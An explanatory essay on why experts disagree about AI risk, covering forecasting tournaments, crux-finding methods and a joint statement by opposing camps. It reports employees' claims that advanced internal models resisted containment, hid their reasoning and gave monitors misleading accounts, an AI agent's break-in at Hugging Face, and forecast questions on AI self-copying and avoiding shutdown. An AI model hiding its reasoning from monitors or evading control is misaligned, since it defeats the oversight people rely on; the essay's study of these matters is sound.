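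When Leahy and Alfour posted this on a forum, one commenter replied that they had stretched the word "lie" and that people can honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere. This seems right, and it suggests a fairer test than the one Leahy and Alfour use. A researcher who would prefer a halt isn't deceiving anyone by promoting a scaling policy if she states that preference when a politician asks.

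A researcher may not volunteer her beliefs about AI risk because she expects to achieve more by keeping the trust of companies and officials until a stronger policy becomes possible. Leahy and Alfour answer that while such people gain influence, the time left before AGI gets shorter. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether she is waiting for the right moment or will never speak, since she would behave much the same either way.

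Other researchers simply disagree with Leahy and Alfour. Someone can believe that a wiser world would stop developing AI, but that careful companies should keep going in this one. About two thirds of the alignment researchers in the 2024 survey favored pausing or slowing AI, which gives the charge some support. But "pausing or slowing" includes much milder views than an immediate halt, so we can't tell from the survey how many people were hiding the view Leahy and Alfour attributed to them.

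Employees face tighter limits because they may have to protect confidential information and may lose their jobs if they criticise their employer. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, notes that some current and former employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to warn the public. If speaking out costs that much, we can't infer that employees who stay silent are content.

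### What employees of Anthropic and OpenAI say privately

Some of those employees have spoken to reporters anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave their monitors a misleading version of it.

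The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that these executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that employees have these fears.

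The report is good evidence that some people inside both companies are seriously alarmed, but it can't show how many. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the people who work there, some may be outsiders, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The companies' leaders had given similar warnings under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment publicly quoted Amodei's statement that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The anonymous employees added doubt about whether the models could ever be released, and distrust of the executives.

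### The suspicion that developers exaggerate

Many people suspect that companies overstate the danger of AI to impress investors or to win rules that would burden smaller rivals. García Martínez reports that British parliamentarians sometimes said chief executives were hyping AI to attract investment, and she calls this a fair concern. The same concern applies to anonymous leaks, since calling a model "too powerful to release" makes the company look good, and employees who own shares could benefit.

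The suspicion fits some warnings better than others. It can't easily explain why Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, left Google to speak about the risks, or why employees would give up their shares to do so. A call to stop training new models is also unlikely to attract investors. AI companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 American elections against politicians they considered not supportive enough of AI development. An industry united in wanting strict rules would not do this. Still, an individual company could welcome a particular law because it would hurt competitors.

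A chief executive may warn about AI both because she sincerely believes it is dangerous and because the warning makes her company look important. The fact that she benefits doesn't show that the warning is false.

### Why listeners discount both

An outsider who can't tell which way a speaker is shading the truth learns little from warnings or from reassurance. Suppose Ben is now a government official, and he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an executive privately considers her company's next model dangerous. She must either warn the public or reassure it. How far Ben should change his mind depends on how much more often worried executives warn than unworried ones do (the numbers are invented):

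| How executives behave | Ben's probability after a warning | Ben's probability after reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of worried and 10% of unworried executives warn | 69% | 3% |
| 60% of worried and 40% of unworried executives warn | 27% | 14% |
| 50% of both warn | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, some worried executives keep quiet to protect the share price and some unworried ones warn for publicity. Ben then hardly reacts to either statement, even if this executive is honest. Other people's insincerity makes her less believable, so she has less reason to take a risk by speaking. Many Americans probably hear AI companies this way. According to Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines, and Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government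 and the industry to regulate AI.

Ben can learn more from statements that an insincere person would be unlikely to make. If one worried employee in ten would give up her shares to warn the public, but only one unworried employee in a hundred would, then seeing an employee do so should raise Ben's estimate that she is worried from 20 percent to 71 percent. This may explain why the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon helped to motivate a bipartisan Senate bill, as the privacy association IAPP reports. It is also a reason to ask what the employees behind the open letters of 2026 gave up by signing. But such a sacrifice is evidence only that the speaker is sincere, and she may still be wrong about the model.

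Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity can persuade people who dismiss warnings. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants at first regarded talk of catastrophic risk as implausible fearmongering. They took it much more seriously after hearing that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most hadn't known about the break-in, and many were horrified. The researchers wanted messages that would build support for regulation, so their results show what persuades people rather than how large the risk is.

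## Searching for the evidence that would change minds

People who disagree about AI can ask each other what would change their minds, then look for evidence as persuasive as the Hugging Face break-in was to the focus groups. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger issue.

Suppose Ann fears a catastrophe mainly because she expects capable AI systems to resist being switched off. This is a crux for her, because she would worry much less if she learned that they won't. Ben isn't worried, because he doubts that any machine could kill people in every remote valley and on every island. If Ann convinced him that AI systems will resist being switched off, he would stay almost as calm as before, and they would still disagree about catastrophe.

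The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that ran workshops on reasoning, taught a method called double crux that helps people avoid such evenings:

1. Each person lists the beliefs that support their opinion.
2. For each belief, they ask themselves whether they would change their opinion if the belief turned out to be false, and they keep only those where the answer is yes.
3. They look for a belief that one of them holds and the other rejects, and that would change either person's opinion if that person turned out to be wrong about it. This is a double crux.
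4. They investigate the double crux instead of the original claim. If it is also too hard to settle, they start again with it as the new claim.

Ann and Ben might find that they disagree about whether an AI could build a lethal weapon without human help. This question is a double crux if Ann would stop worrying once she learned that an AI couldn't, and Ben would start worrying once he learned that it could. They could then learn more by asking engineers and biologists than by arguing.

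The method works best when an opinion rests on one or two beliefs. Opinions about AI risk usually rest on many, so a single discovery might lower someone's estimate of the risk from 20 percent to 15 without changing her mind in the ordinary sense. Researchers have therefore treated cruxes as a matter of degree, measuring both how far an answer would move a forecast and how likely that answer is.

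### A tournament that persuaded hardly anyone

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with an accurate record on short-term questions. The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

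The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Some readers blamed the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Others thought that participants had stopped engaging with each other, or that the tournament had the wrong experts. The institute set up a smaller and more intensive study to test these explanations.

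### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The new study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree or who is right. It ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, and the journal Risk Analysis published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

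The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The concerned group were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

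The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions turned combative.

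The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the world population below one million, or annual world economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | Nine superforecasters and two domain experts | 11 domain experts |
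| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because the public and governments were taking AI more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 percent to 30. A few people responded to arguments. One concerned participant went from 65 percent to 55 after giving more weight to the possibility that an AI would take over without killing everyone. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

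### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. If Alexander was right, the groups would converge once they properly understood each other. To test this, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and compared each group's own arguments with the other group's summary of them.

The lists were similar. Both groups wrote that the sceptics argue that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Both wrote that the concerned group argues that AI is advancing quickly, alignment is unsolved, and competition makes developers careless.

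But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out an argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics missed this even though it is the mirror image of their own main argument. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. The report describes its evidence against Alexander's explanation as "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. Listing someone's arguments takes only a fairly basic understanding of their view, but people who could do this after weeks of work still disagreed by a factor of more than 100.

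### Measuring what an answer is worth

The groups might instead have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they would agree much more once those years had passed. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

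Let U be an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and C a "yes" answer to a possible crux. The value of information is how much a person expects to learn about U from finding out whether C is true:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

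This reproduces the study's figures when the logarithms are base 10. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a move from 15 to 18 percent.

One question was whether, by the end of 2030, the testing organisation METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that the best AI models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated outside the laboratory. These are the forecasts of two participants, under the false names the study gave them:

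| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, before the answer | 22.9% | 0.200% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 30.5% | 0.220% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

For Yael, the value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.234 to someone who starts at 22.9 percent, so the METR question is worth about 1.4 percent of a perfect answer. A question can also be worth nothing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic called Eve puts a 15 percent chance on a yes answer to a question about AI-enabled cyberattacks. A yes would leave her 3 percent chance of catastrophe unchanged, so a no must leave it unchanged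 too.

The value of discrimination is how much an answer would be expected to bring two people together. If D is their disagreement, with D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), then:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if yes + P(not C) × D if no]

Since two people may disagree about P(C), the researchers combined their views by taking the geometric mean of their odds. For Yael and Blake this gives 22.2 percent. Their disagreement is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5 percent less than now. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, because they take the 5 percent directly off the gap in points.)

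That was the study's best result. The METR question was the strongest source of expected agreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and Yael and Blake were the median pair. A yes answer would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected agreement comes from the likelier answer, no, which would reassure Yael.

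### Why each side expects the other to move

Yael doesn't expect to be reassured on average. Before learning the answer, a consistent person's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Yael's numbers give 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9, which matches the original forecast. Someone who expects to be more worried next year already has a reason to be more worried now. One sceptic in the study guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, then realised that the forecast must be too low and multiplied it by ten. The researchers asked everyone for only three of the four numbers and used the equation to calculate the fourth, the forecast after a "no".

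Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does. Using Blake's probability of a yes, Yael's average forecast after the answer is 0.15 × 30.5 + 0.85 × 19.4, or 21.1 percent. So Blake expects Yael's forecast to fall by almost two points, while Yael expects no change on average. Yael expects Blake's forecast to rise, but only from 0.200 percent to 0.204. The expected gap between their forecasts stays at 22.7 points using Yael's probability and falls to 20.9 using Blake's.

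If the two forecasters agreed on the odds of a yes, neither could expect the answer to bring them closer, because each forecast would stay the same on average and so the average gap between them couldn't shrink. They can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about its likely answer and each expects the other to be surprised. The 5 percent is therefore a compromise between two incompatible predictions, and the pair may end up further apart.

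The same equation limits how much a sceptic can expect her forecast to change. Someone at 0.1 percent can't consistently assign more than a 10 percent chance to ending up above 1 percent, because that alone would put her current forecast above 0.1 percent. She can expect little change and still be open-minded. The median sceptic would have moved to 1 percent, a tenfold increase, if METR had found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1 percent chance.

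### The questions that mattered to each side

Participants who could learn the answer to only one question would have chosen very different ones. These are the median forecasts of catastrophe after each answer:

| By 2030 | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
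| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This can be reasonable, because if researchers whom Yael trusts halved their estimates, they would probably have seen something that would persuade Yael too. The median sceptic, though, wouldn't move at all, and one sceptic explained that if those researchers weren't convincing now, their later changes of mind might not be worth following. If the researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would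 lower its own, and the two groups would disagree less. But the researchers probably won't, which would make the concerned group more worried and leave the median sceptic unmoved. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on balance, learning the answer would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10 percent, more than any other question would.

Several popular topics, including faster American economic growth and compulsory testing, had no value as evidence to the median person on either side. If the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, ten participants would think a catastrophe more likely and eight would think it less likely. Some thought such growth would mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would mean that people had learned to control it.

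*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) found no near-term question that explains most of the disagreement, though better ones may exist. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would shift their estimates of extinction risk, wrote 75 questions from the answers, and had eight superforecasters rate them. The questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths to which society responds badly, was still only about 6 percent as informative as a perfect answer. A separate workshop also failed to find near-term disagreements between opposing camps.

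### Disagreement about the next thousand years

The groups might also agree about the near future but expect different things later. Their forecasts of AI's abilities in 2100 were similar, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

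Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They could imagine many goals for an AI, few of which would give it a reason to exterminate anyone. The concerned participants replied that an AI could act through people or computer networks without robots, and that almost any ambitious goal would give it reasons to seize resources humans need.

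The two groups came much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of severe harms: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes at least one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

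The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of severe harm at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the total. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People who seem to be on opposite sides may therefore both want governments to prepare.

Despite the similar totals, the two groups disagreed greatly about what the harm would be. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.02 percent. They also disagreed when the question included outcomes with survivors. The median concerned participant gave a 32 percent chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, and the median sceptic 1 percent.

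### Different ways of judging the future

Rosenberg and colleagues' remaining explanation was that the groups disagree about much more than AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, since many large animals died out after humans arrived.

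The sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction and got a small number, and the concerned group did the same with the steps that lead to survival and also got a small number. Either method can mislead, because dividing a story into enough steps can make almost any ending look unlikely.

The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics preferred to look at how often similar things had happened before. One reader of the institute's summary doubted that this was a real difference in outlook, because people who predict a break with history have to explain why it won't repeat itself, whatever kind of argument they usually like. Another reader agreed but added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. On this view, an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their accurate forecasts probably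 isn't good enough.

This reply is strongest on questions like those that earned the superforecasters their reputation. In one large forecasting project, questions were open for an average of 214 days. Neither group has a record of predicting anything like the fate of humanity in 2100.

The study gives some support to this explanation, but it didn't test it the way it tested near-term cruxes. Researchers could test it by asking the same people about something unrelated to AI and seeing whether the sceptics still distrusted long arguments. An essay on the study's method, *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a list of questions that makes sense to one person may leave out what matters to another.

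### How far to trust the study

Eleven people on each side is a very small sample, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so their medians don't show how common each view is among experts. The researchers wanted to explain the disagreement rather than measure how many experts hold each view, which answers part of this objection. They also checked their rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the same participants. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, only the question about superforecasters changing their minds stood out, and the order of most of the others was largely due to chance.

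The concerned participants spent a median of about four hours a week, less than half as much time as the sceptics. They might have changed their views more if they had spent more effort on the sceptics' case. But Alexander had worried about superforecasters who didn't know the arguments for concern, and the sceptics did spend the time.

Vague definitions are a more serious problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post found several of the questions confusing, and thought that some of the criteria for METR's finding were much harder to meet than others for frontier models that need specialised hardware. Blake and Yael may also have imagined different events when they considered a yes answer. A sceptic may picture a model that barely meets the criteria in a test, while a concerned participant may picture one that escapes and defies a government. They would then seem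 to disagree about what a yes implies, even if they would react the same way to the same event.

People may also guess wrongly about their own future reactions. Concerned participants were asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. Their median answer was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought, but 17 percent after an hour's thought about almost the same question. They also said that particular new policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the study because politicians had begun to pay attention.

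*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more broadly that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than chance, and that a single probability may be a poor way to express it. Suppose one side of a die certainly has a star, three sides might, and two don't. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and reporting one number hides that range. Many participants called their forecasts rough or speculative, so a range might have described their views better. But ranges would have made it harder to calculate how much a new piece of evidence should change those views.

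### How the forecasts have turned out

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, but one appears to have resolved already. It was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on both of those lists, and mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026. The sceptics had given this crux a 20 percent chance of resolving yes, and the concerned group 10 percent. Even such an astonishing advance in AI may barely change the disagreement, because the question was nearly worthless as a crux. A yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe only from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned forecast would be slightly lower after a yes than after a no.

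Recent alarms alone don't settle the stronger cruxes. Employees' accounts of models that were hard to contain would count towards the METR question only if an evaluator concluded that models had all three abilities. Another question, about AI systems that seek power, lists hacking by an AI acting on its own, such as a break-in, but also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the system afterwards.

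The 2022 tournament offers a larger test. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
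|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found no significant relation between how well people predicted the next three years and what they believed about long-term risk, including extinction.

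Benjamin Todd came to a similar conclusion about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored forecasts covering 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters, for example, expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July.

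These results weaken one of the sceptics' reasons for calm, their belief that technology usually takes longer than enthusiasts expect. They are a good reason to give less weight to a date like 2450. They are much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would want to harm people, or could kill everyone if it did. The sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, so its arrival earlier than they predicted wouldn't refute their whole case.

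Because tournaments take years to score, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. It began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who make new forecasts roughly every month. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence, will by then affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the tournament's experts gave it 9 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

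## Written statements of what opponents agree on

People who search for a crux sometimes fail to find one because they expect the same things to happen soon. They can still write down what they agree on and publish it under all their names.

A jointly signed text establishes agreement better than two separate texts that happen to agree. Suppose Ann and Ben each publish an essay calling for outside audits of AI models. An official who has read only Ann's doesn't know that Ben agrees. If she reads both, she may still wonder whether they mean the same thing by "audit". If Ann and Ben sign one text, anyone who reads it knows that both accept it. Each has seen the other's name under the final wording, so their agreement is common knowledge between them. If Ben later tells a committee that audits are pointless, Ann can quote the text he signed.

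To reach agreement, Ann may still have accepted a sentence she didn't quite believe. And as with any report, publishing the text doesn't by itself make their agreement common knowledge among the officials who might act on it.

### The joint essay of November 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to change the world profoundly but gradually. Readers saw the two texts as opposite extremes, and the teams debated each other in public. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team argued against six of Narayanan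 and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

In July 2025, CSET hosted a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who had attended with Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, then brought a group together and drafted a statement. Kapoor, Larsen, Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

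The six first had to settle what they meant by "strong AGI". They defined it as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, only faster and cheaper. They then listed eleven points of agreement, and under most of them they recorded what they still disputed:

| Subject | What all six accept | What they still dispute |
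|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | The *AI 2027* authors think this might stop being true somewhat earlier |
| | Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether it is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it requires slow feedback from the real world |
| | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | How much a high score shows about real work |
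| | AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before then | Whether people will fix those failures within about ten years or much later |
| | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Dangers | Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could control superhuman AI |
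| | Today's AI must not control critical systems | The *AI 2027* authors might hand over some decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| | A secret, rapid improvement of AI by AI would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause rapid improvement at all |
| Policy | Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check their models | None recorded |
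| | Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing | None recorded |
| | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None recorded |

Some of these agreements are less impressive than they look. The second forecast nearly follows from the definition, since a machine that matches top humans at everything would almost certainly change the world. The first policy point, however, includes detail that a legislator could use, such as stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for independent researchers. Before the essay, a company lobbyist could have dismissed such ideas as the demands of people who expect superintelligence by 2027, but that is harder now that two of those people's best-known critics have endorsed them.

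### Why the authors didn't meet in the middle

Two months earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had written that they found it hard to imagine a position halfway between the two, because each side has its own account of how technology changes society and someone who borrows from both may contradict herself. They added that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

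They also gave examples of the two sides talking past each other. The *AI 2027* team would ask what the world would look like in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, and considered it a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor offered no detailed scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to someone who already shares the other side's assumptions. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treated recursive self-improvement (AI that makes better AI, which then makes still better AI) as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI system, where better design can't remove them.

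This describes well why the earlier exchanges went badly, but as a defence it makes the outlook almost impossible to criticise, because critics would have to adopt all of it before judging any of its claims. The joint essay is evidence that they don't have to, since six people from both sides agreed on a definition of strong AGI and on several things that follow from it.

Their agreement consists of claims that each side reached for its own reasons, not a middle position between them. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029 because they don't expect it any time soon. The *AI 2027* side accepted it "only barely". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. (Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027, the year in their scenario's title, had been only their single most likely year.)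 Slightly faster progress would have been enough to make the *AI 2027* side withdraw its agreement, but not Narayanan and Kapoor.

### How the predictions look in December 2026

The forecast about benchmarks has held up well. Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028, AI would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports on three leading models of 2025, that is, match or beat human experts on them. By 2026, Princeton University was describing major benchmarks as increasingly saturated. This was one reason for CRUX, a new project in which 17 researchers give AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and closely study what happens.

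CRUX also provides some evidence about everyday tasks. The authors had said that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with two errors, one of which a person had to fix. This is a harder job than booking a flight, and the agent did nearly all of it. But the earlier prediction was about reliability, and a single trial can't show how often an agent would fail. The prediction was also so cautious that hardly any result in 2029 could prove it wrong.

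They made a bolder prediction about science, writing that in early 2029 the world would probably look basically as it did in 2025, and AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". Yet on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The next day, two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematics library confirmed that the proof was correct.

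Claude had some human guidance on that proof. Alpöge says in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that he had Claude combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and guided it to a matching situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* likewise judged that the result, unlike other recent results from AI, seemed to need the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge's account is the main evidence of who did what, because nobody can yet follow the argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages.

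An earlier result is better evidence against the prediction. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of those zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to keep going. They had chosen the problem, and two of the company's mathematicians checked the answer. But a doctoral student who made the same discovery after being given a topic and some encouragement would get credit for it.

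In October, OpenAI released 377 results at once, including a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. OpenAI named no human author on the paper, so the byline doesn't show how much human help the model had.

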